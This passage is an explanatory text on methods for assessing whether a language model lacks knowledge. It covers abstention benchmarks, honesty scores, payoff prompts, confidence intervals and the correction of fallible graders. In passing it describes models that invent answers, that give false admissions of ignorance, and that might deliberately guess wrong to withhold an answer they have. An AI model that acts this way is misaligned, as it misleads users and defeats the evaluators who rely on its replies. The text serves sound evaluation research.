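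Supplying the facts can also make the question too easy, because the model may find the answer in the prompt without reasoning. An invented parallel, like the problems about alchemy, avoids this. The assessor could say that the port of Tarn paid its taxes to the northern kingdom, that the southern kingdom had a larger treasury, and that pirates then seized Tarn. The assessor would then ask which kingdom lost revenue. A model that answers this correctly but gets the Carthage question wrong can make the inference, so it more likely lacks a fact about Carthage or cannot recall it.

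## Interpreting "I don't know"

A model may reply "I don't know" to a question it could answer, or confidently answer one it has no information about. An assessor therefore has to treat both the presence and the absence of "I don't know" as evidence that can mislead.

### Four combinations

A model may or may not be ignorant, and it may or may not admit ignorance. Suppose someone asks a model for a person's birthday:

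| | Says "I don't know" | Gives a date |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignorant** | Correct admission | Unadmitted ignorance: it makes up a date |
| **Not ignorant** | False admission: it gives the right date when told to answer anyway | It gives the right date |

An assessor cannot fill in this table from one set of replies, because the working definition of ignorance counts a refusal as a failure to resolve the question. A model that always declined would be ignorant of everything. Suppose a model replies "Canberra" in 8 runs out of 20 and "I don't know" in the other 12. Its rate is 0.4, below a threshold of 0.8. The assessor then repeats the test, telling the model always to give its best guess, and it replies "Canberra" in 19 runs out of 20. The model is ignorant under the first conditions but not under the second, so most of its admissions were false. To interpret admissions, an assessor needs both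 rates and has to allow for lucky guesses in the second.

Unadmitted ignorance can occur with or without second-order ignorance. A model that invents a birthday may be ignorant of its own ignorance, or it may have information that it lacks the date and still produce one. The assessor can ask the model in a new conversation whether it knows the date. If it answers yes, second-order ignorance is more likely. A correct admission is also weak evidence that a model has recognized its ignorance, since a model that declined every question would be right whenever it was ignorant. The assessor should include questions that the model can answer, to check that it doesn't decline those too. A model might also withhold an answer that it has, and forcing it to guess would not reliably expose this, since it could guess wrongly on purpose.

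Several other replies decline to answer without admitting ignorance:

| Reply | What it claims | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | The model lacks the answer | When is Adam Kalai's birthday? |
| "Nobody knows." | No one has the answer | Can White force a win in chess? |
| "That assumes something false." | The question has no true direct answer | Is England or France closer to Middle-earth? |
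| "It depends what you mean." | The question leaves something out | Which continent is the most diverse? |

The last three replies are claims about the question, and a model that gives one of them correctly shows knowledge. Many tests count all four replies as abstention, so their results are weaker evidence of ignorance.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Early tests asked whether models express uncertainty about questions that have no definite answer. Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, paid online workers to write 3,437 such questions in six categories:

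| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Future | What will be the top performing stock in 10 years? |
| Unsolved problem | Is there a physics theory that can explain everything? |
| Controversial | How do you describe happiness? |
| False assumption | Which city would hold the next Olympics if Detroit hadn't been elected? |
| Counterfactual | What would happen if the US had lost the Independence War? |
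| Ambiguous | What is the exact weight of a watermelon? |

The researchers matched these unanswerable questions with 3,447 similar answerable ones and checked whether each reply expressed uncertainty. They report the F1 score, which is high only if a model expresses uncertainty about most of the unanswerable questions and few of the others. GPT-4 scored 0.76.

They also trained small Llama 2 models on the questions. The 13-billion-parameter chat model improved from 0.55 to 0.79, slightly above GPT-4, though the trained models generally became a little less accurate on ordinary questions. A few hundred examples produced clear gains. So few examples can hardly have taught the models which scientific problems are unsolved. The training more likely changed how the models replied to certain kinds of question.

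Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench*, a test of more than 35,000 questions, from 17 existing question sets and three that they adapted themselves. It covers unknown answers, false premises, facts that have changed since training, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. For the three adapted sets, they made mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

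Their main measure was recall, or how often a model abstained on questions that called for it. Any reply without a definitive answer counted as abstaining, including one with caveats or a partial answer. A small language model judged the replies and matched human labels 88% of the time. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Model size had almost no effect on recall, even between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

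Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, with the ordinary models from which they were made. Recall was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it was lower even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training raises accuracy. The models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but not in their final answers. Some models made up the missing information.

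Both kinds of model had better recall when the system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question) described when to abstain. A model's failure to abstain therefore depends partly on its instructions.

The strongest models tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, and the 24% figure comes from only two pairs. The test is also only indirect evidence about ignorance, because most of its questions have no answer that a model could fail to know. A failure shows at most that the model did not recognize the defect in the question.

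### The question's defect or the model's limit

What to do next depends on why a model says "I don't know". If the question leaves something out, the user has to supply it, but if the model lacks a fact, a web search may help. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could tell these two cases apart. For each of more than 3,500 questions, a model had to give an answer, reply "Data Uncertain" if the question had no unique answer, or "Model Uncertain" if there was a unique answer but the model couldn't reach it.

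The first label was correct for subjective questions and for mathematics problems with a condition removed. The second was correct whenever a model failed on a question that had an answer, so whether it applied depended on the model. These questions included olympiad mathematics and trivia that normally requires a web search.

Ren and colleagues computed an F1 score for each label. For "Model Uncertain", let R be the share of a model's failures on answerable questions that it labelled correctly, and let E be the share of unanswerable questions to which it wrongly gave the same label. Then

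P = R / (R + E) and F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a model labels 60% of its failures correctly and wrongly gives the label to 20% of the unanswerable questions, P is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67. The table gives some of the results as percentages:

| Model | Knowledge: question's defect | Knowledge: own limit | Mathematics: question's defect | Mathematics: own limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
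| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, ordinary | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

On the knowledge questions, every model was better at recognizing defective questions than at recognizing its own limits. The last two rows suggest that reasoning training can make a model worse at admitting its limits, since the reasoning version was slightly more accurate in mathematics but never correctly admitted that a problem was beyond it. For all five sizes of Qwen3, the reasoning version scored lower at recognizing its own limits in mathematics, but for three of the five it scored higher on the knowledge questions. The effect of reasoning therefore depends on the subject.

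Models were sometimes right to decline a question but gave the wrong reason. One question asked which phrase an editor had removed, as a joke, from the Wikipedia page for "Dragon" on a leap day before 2008. The question is precise, but models that didn't know the answer often called it vague. Another problem said that Marissa makes three quarters as many pounds of chocolates in an hour as Ruiz makes in two hours, and asked for their total over 12 hours. Nobody can solve this without knowing how fast one of them works, but models blamed their own limitations.

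False admissions of ignorance can apparently raise the score for recognizing one's own limits. A model that declines an answerable question has failed to answer it, so the reply "Model Uncertain" seems to count as correct even if the model could have answered. The researchers also report accuracy, which would expose a model that declined every question, but only making the model guess could show which particular admissions were false.

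### Why admission and ignorance come apart

Marking rules are one cause. Suppose a test gives α points for a correct answer, deducts β for a wrong one and gives γ for abstaining. A model whose answer has a probability p of being correct can expect pα − (1 − p)β points from answering, so answering pays if

p > (β + γ) / (α + β)

The usual marking rules give one point for a correct answer (α = 1) and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The confidence threshold for answering is therefore 0, which rewards guessing, an incentive Kalai and colleagues criticized in 2025. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by their scores on the usual tests will tend to choose one that guesses. If a wrong answer lost one point, the threshold would be 0.5.

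Ren and colleagues provide direct evidence that rewards have this effect. They trained two copies of the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so the differences between the copies came from the training. They trained the first only on mathematics problems that had answers. Its accuracy in mathematics barely changed, but its score fell from 68.6 to 21.4 for recognizing defective problems and from 23.3 to 13.3 for recognizing its own limits. They trained the second on a mixture that included impossible and extremely difficult problems. A correct answer or label earned a point, a wrong "Model Uncertain" label earned nothing, and any other reply lost a point. This copy scored 68.5 for recognizing defective problems, almost the same as the original model, and 53.5 for recognizing its own limits.

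The wording of a prompt can cause the opposite mistake. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, asked three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to judge whether the conclusions of logic problems were true or false. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. One model wrote that it had chosen "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty". Adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions made little difference.

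The researchers then removed the extra option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% of them right, and Ling and colleagues conclude that they had been able to answer all along. The figure supports a weaker conclusion, because guessing alone would give 50%. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the problems and guesses the rest, then

k + (1 − k) / 2 = 0.66

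which makes k about 0.32. On this estimate, about a third of the abstentions were false admissions, and in the rest the model had no answer better than a guess. Most of the lost accuracy could also come from guesses that the models no longer made. If they had been guessing on all 34.5% of the problems, abstaining would have cost them about 17 points.

Choosing "Unknown" may not have been an admission of ignorance. In the two sets of logic problems, "Unknown" is also the correct label for conclusions that the premises neither prove nor refute, so a model that chose it may have been wrongly claiming that the premises didn't settle the conclusion. This would explain why the models, when prompted for a reason, answered in at least 94.6% of cases that the problem was unanswerable, and hardly ever that they had been unable to solve it.

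Repeating the question would not have exposed the effect, because the models abstained in all three further runs on 66.1% of the affected problems. An assessor should therefore run the test both with and without an option to abstain. The effect also depended on the model. Among small Gemma models, versions trained to follow instructions chose "Unknown" more often than versions without that training, but the difference largely disappeared at 26 billion parameters and above.

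Models may also detect a flaw in a question and answer the question anyway. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected more than 15,000 faulty science questions from students and tested four older models on 1,000 that two annotators had independently judged faulty. One example gives a classifier's accuracy as 95%, precision as 90% and recall as 85% on balanced data, and asks for the F1 score. GPT-4 calculated 0.874, although the three figures are inconsistent. With 100 positive and 100 negative cases, that precision and recall would give an accuracy of about 88%. GPT-4 found the inconsistency when asked whether the question had a problem.

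The table shows how often the models identified the fault under three prompts:

| Model | Question alone | Told to mention any problem | Asked whether there is a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

The last column probably overstates what the models could detect. Every question in the test was faulty, so a program that always reported a problem would have scored 100%. Without results for sound questions, nobody can tell how much of the 95% reflects recognition rather than a tendency to say "yes". Answering a faulty question is also sometimes reasonable. One question wrongly stated that quenching and tempering are the same, then asked how enthalpy applies to metallurgy. GPT-4 explained enthalpy, which was the main point of the question, but a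 good reply would also have corrected the mistake.

A training experiment gives better evidence that the models had information they were not using. Ahn and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B on its own answers to faulty questions and its own diagnoses of them. They taught it to choose between answering and diagnosing before it wrote anything else. On questions without a hint, it then identified 67.8% of the faults, up from 10.8% before training. Because the diagnoses were Qwen's own, the training mainly changed when it used its ability to find faults. The training may also have increased false alarms. A version trained on a GPT model's outputs gave a diagnosis instead of an answer on about 13% of the questions in an ordinary test of causal judgement.

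An assessor can use the same comparison on a single question. If a model answers a question that has a false presupposition, the assessor asks it in a new conversation whether the question has a problem, and asks the same about several sound questions. If the model finds a problem only in the question with the false presupposition, it has the relevant information but failed to use it when answering.

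### A behavioural measure of epistemic honesty

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (August 2026) combines admissions, errors and stated confidence in one score, the Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ). Its authors describe epistemic honesty as claiming only as much as one's evidence justifies. A program sorts each reply into one of four classes: abstaining, hedging (answering with a qualification), correct without qualification, and wrong without qualification. The score has three parts:

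- **Restraint (EHQ₁)** is the share of replies that abstain or hedge.
- **Avoidance of falsehood (EHQ₂)** is 1 minus the share of replies that are wrong without qualification.
- **Calibration (EHQ₃)** measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, using only replies that give an unqualified answer.

For the third part, the model gives its confidence from 0 to 100 in a separate turn. The program groups the answers into ten confidence bands, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. EHQ₃ is 1 minus this average. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with an average confidence of 95%, and 40 are correct. It gives another 100 with an average confidence of 55%, and 45 are correct. The gaps are 0.55 and 0.10, their average is 0.325, and EHQ₃ is 0.675.

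The overall score is

EHQ = 0.30 × EHQ₁ + 0.45 × EHQ₂ + 0.25 × EHQ₃

The researchers chose the weights, and gave the most to avoiding falsehood because they consider a flat falsehood the worst outcome. The first two parts differ only by the share of correct, unqualified answers, and the correlation between these parts across the models was 0.99. The overall score therefore depends mostly on how often a model holds back.

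The test has 3,000 questions, with 750 in each of four categories: invented people, places and things; events after a model's training data ended; obscure but true facts; and documents from which the researchers had removed the value that the question asks for. They tested 14 models with reasoning, web search and other tools switched off. Some of the results were:

| Model | Restraint | Avoidance of falsehood | Calibration | EHQ |
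|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Claude models took the top four places. Claude 5 Sonnet came first even though it declined questions less often than the other three, because its stated confidence was much better calibrated. GPT-5.4 mini rarely declined and its answers were usually wrong, but its stated confidence was the second best calibrated in the group, so a user could still learn something from it.

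A model may be good at indicating one kind of missing information and poor at indicating another. Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented things but first on documents with a missing value, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented things and eleventh on documents. To find out whether a model will indicate that a contract doesn't state a price, an assessor should test it on contracts.

The newer model scored higher in all four comparisons between an older and a newer model of the same family, by 0.05 on average. This is weak evidence of a trend, since four improvements out of four would happen by chance one time in sixteen. The test excluded models whose reasoning could not be switched off, so the results may not apply to them.

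The sorting program is the weakest part of the method. Two people who independently classified 560 of the replies agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The program's kappa against the final human labels was only 0.41, or 0.67 when it just had to separate restraint from unqualified answers. It missed many cases of restraint, more of them in other models than in Claude models, so the scores probably overstate Claude's lead. When the researchers recalculated the scores for this sample from the human labels, the same four models ranked highest.

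Technical faults can also look like dishonesty. About a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies stopped mid-sentence because of a fault on the provider's side, and the program treated the fragments as answers. The model could have placed anywhere from sixth to fifteenth depending on how one counts the fragments, so the researchers left it out of the ranking.

The paper's subtitle calls EHQ "fully behavioral" and "non-cognitive". This is true of the calculation, which uses only replies and stated confidence. But interpreting the result as honesty requires assumptions about what the model knows and what its statements mean.

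One assumption is that the model doesn't know the answers. This is safe for a value that the researchers removed from an invented document, but doubtful for obscure facts. The models answered 23.6% of the obscure-fact questions correctly and without qualification, so they may have known the answers to some of the questions on which they held back. The score rewards such false admissions of ignorance. A model that declined every question would get perfect marks for restraint and avoiding falsehood, but its overall score would be undefined because calibration can't be computed without answers.

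Another assumption is that a model's stated confidence is its estimate of the chance that its answer is correct. The researchers' data show that this can be false. They told models to state a confidence of 0 if they had not given an answer, but models did so in only 7% to 80% of abstentions, depending on the model. Some stated 95% or more, perhaps meaning that they were confident in their decision to decline. The researchers therefore excluded abstentions from the calibration score, but if models mean different things by the number when they abstain, they may also mean different things by it when they answer.

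The researchers also drew on psychology to choose the parts. They took the distinction between monitoring one's knowledge and controlling one's behaviour from work on human memory, and used calibration as a stand-in for monitoring. EHQ is best understood as a measure of caution and calibration on questions that a model probably can't answer. The researchers say that it does not measure a model's internal knowledge.

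### Telling a model what an error costs

Since marking rules encourage guessing, an assessor might state different rules in the prompt. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) told models that a correct answer would earn one point, a wrong one would lose one, and "I don't know" would earn 0.4. By the formula above, answering has the higher expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds (1 + 0.4) / (1 + 1) = 0.7. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The points appeared only in the prompt and were not used to train the model.

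Whenever a model declined to answer, the researchers asked for its best guess, which helps to separate correct admissions of ignorance from false ones. They used PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, and compared their payoff prompt with two alternatives. In one, they told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. In the other, they collected an answer and a confidence score for every question, then kept only the most confident answers, as many as the model had given under the payoff prompt.

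The published rates for GPT-5 mini imply the following results per 100 questions, rounded to whole numbers:

| Method | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Declined, then guessed correctly | Declined, then guessed wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 23 | 6 | 26 | 45 |
| Payoffs, confidence and principles | 36 | 20 | 9 | 35 |
| Withholding the least confident answers | 38 | 18 | 8 | 35 |

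These columns correspond roughly to the four combinations of ignorance and admission, though some correct guesses may have been lucky. Under the simple instruction, the model declined 71 questions and then guessed 26 of them correctly, so more than a third of its admissions may have been false. Under the payoff prompt, the figure was about a fifth, so "I don't know" was better evidence of ignorance under that prompt. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions under the simple instruction, which made its admissions almost useless as evidence.

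The researchers scored each method by taking the share of wrong guesses that the model withheld and subtracting the share of correct guesses that it withheld. A model that declines at random scores 0, and one that withholds every wrong answer and no correct one scores 1. On average over the three models tested, the payoff prompt scored 28.7% higher than the best alternative that left the same number of questions answered. But for GPT-5 mini, the payoff prompt scored slightly lower than withholding the least confident answers (0.44 against 0.48), although its confidence scores were better calibrated.

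GPT-5 mini also did not follow the payoffs exactly. If it had answered only when its chance of being right was above 70%, more than 70% of its answers should have been correct, but only 64.5% were. Either it overestimated its chances or it did not weigh the points according to the formula. Stating payoffs in the prompt is therefore a reasonable way to get more informative admissions, but an assessor can't assume that the model's actual threshold matches the stated one. The researchers report similar patterns on a second set of factual questions. The questions in both sets had short answers that a program could check, so the results may not carry over to questions like why Rome fell.

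### Asking what is missing

An assessor can learn more from an "I don't know" by asking the model to complete a short form stating how it understands the question, what is missing, whether the gap is in the question or in its own knowledge, and what information would settle it. The assessor can check each entry. For the question about the dog, a good form would say that the weight is missing and that the owner has to supply it. The assessor then adds that the dog weighs 12 kg, and the model should reply that the prescribed dose is 60 mg. As a control, the assessor instead supplies something irrelevant, such as the dog's name, and the model should still decline to give a dose.

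If the model's response cites a missing fact, the assessor can supply it in the same way. If the response cites a problem with the question, the assessor should check whether the question is actually flawed, because Ren and colleagues found that models lacking the answer described precise questions as vague.

The evidence for such forms is limited but encouraging. Ren and colleagues found that asking models to choose between their two labels reduced accuracy no more than simply allowing "I don't know". The total number of abstentions also barely changed for the two models whose replies they broke down on one set of questions. The reasons models give for declining are much less reliable than the decision to decline, even after training.

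Supplying the missing information has stronger support as a method, at least for documents. EHQ restored the values it had removed from some of its documents and asked the same questions again. In 95.8% of the pairs, the model declined to answer when the value was missing and gave it correctly when it was there. The models had no trouble reading the documents, so their admissions of ignorance on these questions depended on the missing value.

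## Three questions taken from start to verdict

In this worked example with invented data, an assessor tests one language model on all three running questions. Before collecting any replies, the assessor writes down how to judge them:

| | Capital of Australia | Drug for blood pressure | Fall of Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | One correct answer | Mention-some for a quiz, mention-all for a pharmacy reference | One acceptable explanation |
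| What resolves the question | Naming Canberra and no other city | Some: a drug on a fixed list of 40. All: coverage of at least 0.8 and precision of at least 0.95 | Meeting all four conditions for a good explanation, judged by a fixed set of histories |
| Threshold for r | 0.9 | 0.8 on each reading | 0.6 |
| Wordings | 8 | 6 | 20 |

A sample gives only an estimate of r, the average rate of resolving replies, so the assessor also calculates a 95% confidence interval. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. If the whole interval is at or above the threshold, the model is not ignorant. If the whole interval is below the threshold, the model is ignorant. If the threshold falls inside the interval, the verdict is undecided.

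### The capital of Australia

The assessor collects ten replies to each of the eight wordings. The model answers "Canberra" 78 times and "Sydney" twice, each time under a different wording, so the observed rate is 0.975.

The simplest interval, called the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n the number of replies. It fails when p is close to 0 or 1. For 20 correct replies out of 20, it runs from 1 to 1, as if 20 replies proved that the model could never make a mistake. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples:

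(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For 78 out of 80, this gives an interval of 0.91 to 0.99, which is above the threshold. A smaller sample might not have been enough. Even if a model makes no mistakes, it takes 35 replies for the whole interval to be above 0.9, and 73 for it to be above 0.95.

The assessor then checks that the model isn't relying on a habit such as agreeing with every statement. The assessor asks 20 times each whether Canberra is the capital, whether Sydney is, and whether it is false that Canberra is, and the model answers correctly 59 times out of 60. It also names Canberra every time it is asked where the federal parliament sits, and it never declines to answer.

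The verdict is that the model is not ignorant of the capital. The two wrong replies look due to chance in sampling, since the same wordings produced "Canberra" in the other nine runs.

### A drug that lowers blood pressure

For the quiz, the assessor collects ten replies to each of the six wordings. Of the 60 replies, 29 name amlodipine, 18 name lisinopril, 9 name losartan, and 4 advise the user to see a doctor. The rate is 56/60, or 0.93, with an interval of 0.84 to 0.97, so the model passes.

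The four refusals don't affect the verdict, but the assessor checks their cause by repeating the same wordings in new conversations and asking for a best guess. The model names a correct drug every time, so it probably refused for safety reasons and not because it lacked an answer.

For the pharmacy reference, the assessor holds 40 conversations with the model. In each one, the assessor asks for every drug on the market for high blood pressure, then asks twice more for any the model has missed. The model names an average of 24 of the 40 listed drugs, a coverage of 0.6, and few of its entries are wrong. Three of the 40 conversations reach both required levels. The interval for that proportion is 0.03 to 0.20, far below the threshold of 0.8, so the model is ignorant on this reading.

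The assessor can also check whether the model has information about the drugs it leaves out. Across all 40 conversations, the model names 33 of the listed drugs. The assessor asks about the other seven one at a time, mixed with seven drugs for unrelated conditions. The model recognizes five of the seven and rejects all the unrelated drugs, so it probably has some information about those five but does not recall them unless they are named. It may have no information about the remaining two. Kirsten and colleagues similarly distinguish the answers a model gives under ordinary prompting, which they call accessible diversity, from those that more deliberate probing can recover.

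Overall, the model is partly ignorant in Nottelmann's sense. It knows enough for the quiz but not for the pharmacy reference.

### The fall of Rome

The assessor completes the question by asking why the Western Roman Empire collapsed in the fifth century while the eastern empire survived. A historian marks one reply to each of the 20 wordings, and 14 meet all four conditions. Of the other six, four do not explain why the eastern empire survived, one gives a false date, and one says only that historians disagree.

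The observed rate is 0.70, but the Wilson interval runs from 0.48 to 0.85, so we can't tell whether the true rate meets the 0.6 threshold. In its last reply, the model gives an acceptable answer when the assessor asks for the best-supported explanation. Counting that reply as a pass would raise the interval to 0.53 to 0.89, which still includes 0.6.

The assessor also asks the model the four kinds of further question about each of the 14 acceptable explanations, and ten hold up. If the test had required the model to use its explanation as well as state it, the rate would have been 0.5, with an interval of 0.30 to 0.70, and the verdict would also have been undecided.

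If the observed rate stayed at 0.70, more replies would narrow the interval as follows:

| Replies | Acceptable | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 0.48 to 0.85 |
| 40 | 28 | 0.55 to 0.82 |
| 80 | 56 | 0.59 to 0.79 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.60 to 0.78 |
| 200 | 140 | 0.63 to 0.76 |
| 400 | 280 | 0.65 to 0.74 |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many replies. An observed rate p clears a threshold θ when the number of replies exceeds

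3.84 × θ(1 − θ) / (p − θ)²

For a rate of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.6, this is about 93 replies. For a rate of 0.65, it is about 369, because the rate is closer to the threshold. The assessor should choose the size of the second sample in advance, since adding replies until the interval clears the threshold makes a wrong verdict more likely.

For comparison, Xiao and colleagues found that KScope's classifications stabilized at 100 replies to 20 paraphrases, though they checked this with only one model and one set of medical questions.

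### More replies or more wordings

Collecting 200 replies to a single wording would be easier than writing 20 wordings, but it would measure how often the model succeeds with that wording only. Suppose the model gives an acceptable explanation 90% of the time under half the wordings and 50% of the time under the other half, so that r is 0.7. An assessor who happens to choose one of the better wordings might find 180 acceptable replies out of 200, with an interval of 0.85 to 0.93, which is narrow but does not contain r.

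If the assessor draws W wordings at random from a large range and collects k replies to each, the variance of the estimate is

B/W + S/(Wk)

Here B is the variance of the rates between wordings, and S is the average variance of replies to the same wording. In the example, B is 0.04 and S is 0.17. The square root of the total is the standard error, or the typical size of the error in the estimated rate:

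| Design | Replies | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 200 replies | 200 | 0.20 |
| 20 wordings, 1 reply each | 20 | 0.10 |
| 20 wordings, 10 replies each | 200 | 0.05 |

Twenty replies to different wordings give a better estimate than 200 replies to one wording, because extra replies reduce only the second term.

If the assessor's stated range is exactly the 20 wordings on the list, and each gets the same number of replies, B drops out of the formula and the Wilson interval is, if anything, slightly too wide. To extend the verdict to other wordings that users might choose, the assessor has to treat the list as a sample. A cluster bootstrap can then estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing wordings at random from the list, each with all its replies, and recording how much the overall rate changes. In tests of strategic reasoning, *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating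 Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) found that cluster bootstrap intervals were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals. The groups there shared a game and its history as well as a prompt, so the difference was not due to wording alone.

The effect of wording varies between tasks. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in a safety test, while the choice of grader accounted for 43.8%. On a multiple-choice test, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. But Messing also cites a study in which changes in wording that preserved the meaning explained nearly half the variance in performance. An assessor should therefore run a small pilot with several wordings before deciding how to divide the replies.

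### Correcting for a fallible grader

For the second round on Rome, the assessor collects ten replies to each of the 20 wordings. Marking 200 explanations would take the historian days, so a second language model marks them against the four conditions and passes 140. If all its marks were correct, the interval would be 0.63 to 0.76 and the tested model would not be ignorant.

A grader's sensitivity is the share of good replies that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails. To estimate them, the assessor needs a calibration set of replies marked by both the grader and a human. Here the set contains 80 replies by the same model to similar questions about late Roman history, of which the historian passed 40 and failed 40. The grader passes 38 of the 40 good replies and fails 34 of the 40 bad ones, so its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.85.

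The replies that the grader passes include most of the good ones and some of the bad ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the Roman replies, this is (0.70 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.55/0.80, or about 0.69. The correction is small because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. With this grader, they cancel exactly at a true rate of 0.75. The uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below 0.75 and too low when it is above. At a true rate of 0.2, for example, the uncorrected rate would be 0.31.

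The interval changes more than the estimate does. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that allows for uncertainty about the grader as well as about the replies. If a is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the variance is approximately

[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

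where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good replies in the calibration set. With their adjustments for small samples, the interval for Rome is 0.58 to 0.81, which includes 0.6 again. About half the variance comes from the calibration set. With 400 replies and 200 calibration replies in the same proportions, the lower end would rise to 0.61.

Some graders need a much larger correction. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), human raters judged 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions correct, but the model grader passed only 62.1%. Its specificity was 0.97, but its sensitivity was 0.85, partly because it failed correct answers that lacked detail.

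The formula becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero. It also assumes that the grader is equally accurate on the calibration replies and the test replies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where this assumption failed. On biology questions, one grader could barely tell correct from incorrect answers by Gemma 3, but it did better with Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but when the correction used the same calibration set for both models, it made Gemma look 33 points less accurate, with an interval for the difference that excluded zero.

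The calibration set should therefore come from the model under test, preferably from the same question. Fiedler got better results with prediction-powered inference, which starts from the average of the human marks and refines it with the grader's marks. If the grader is poor, the method relies almost entirely on the human marks.

The correction is needed even when a grader agrees closely with humans. In the simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), tests on uncorrected grades produced too many false findings. For many measures of agreement on numerical marks, the risk of false findings was highest when agreement was almost perfect. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items and requires at least 15 human marks for a correction.

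### How far experts agree on open answers

The correction treats the historian's marks as the truth, but another historian might mark the same replies differently. Agreement varies widely across studies of open answers, both among experts and between experts and models.

*BLUEX v2* (2026) had two people and a model apply yes-or-no criteria to answers from Brazilian university entrance exams. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked experts and a model which of two automatically generated research reports was better. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) used short essays on topics such as the history of electricity. Of the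 material judged in these studies, those essays are the closest to explanations of Rome's fall.

| Study | Measure | Between experts | Between model and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BLUEX v2* | Kappa | 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.69 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Same choice | 58% | 68% |
| Corsi and colleagues | Correlation | 0.47 to 0.93 in earlier studies | 0.67 for the best model at Cambridge, lower elsewhere |
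| Yeadon and colleagues, essays | Rank correlation | 0.05 | Near zero |

The models were much better at marking structured physics questions. When they had the official solution, their marks had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.89 with human marks. But they relied on that solution too much. When the researchers supplied a false one, the average error of the models' combined marks rose from 8% to 32% of the available marks. A mistake in an assessor's reference answer could distort the grades in the same way.

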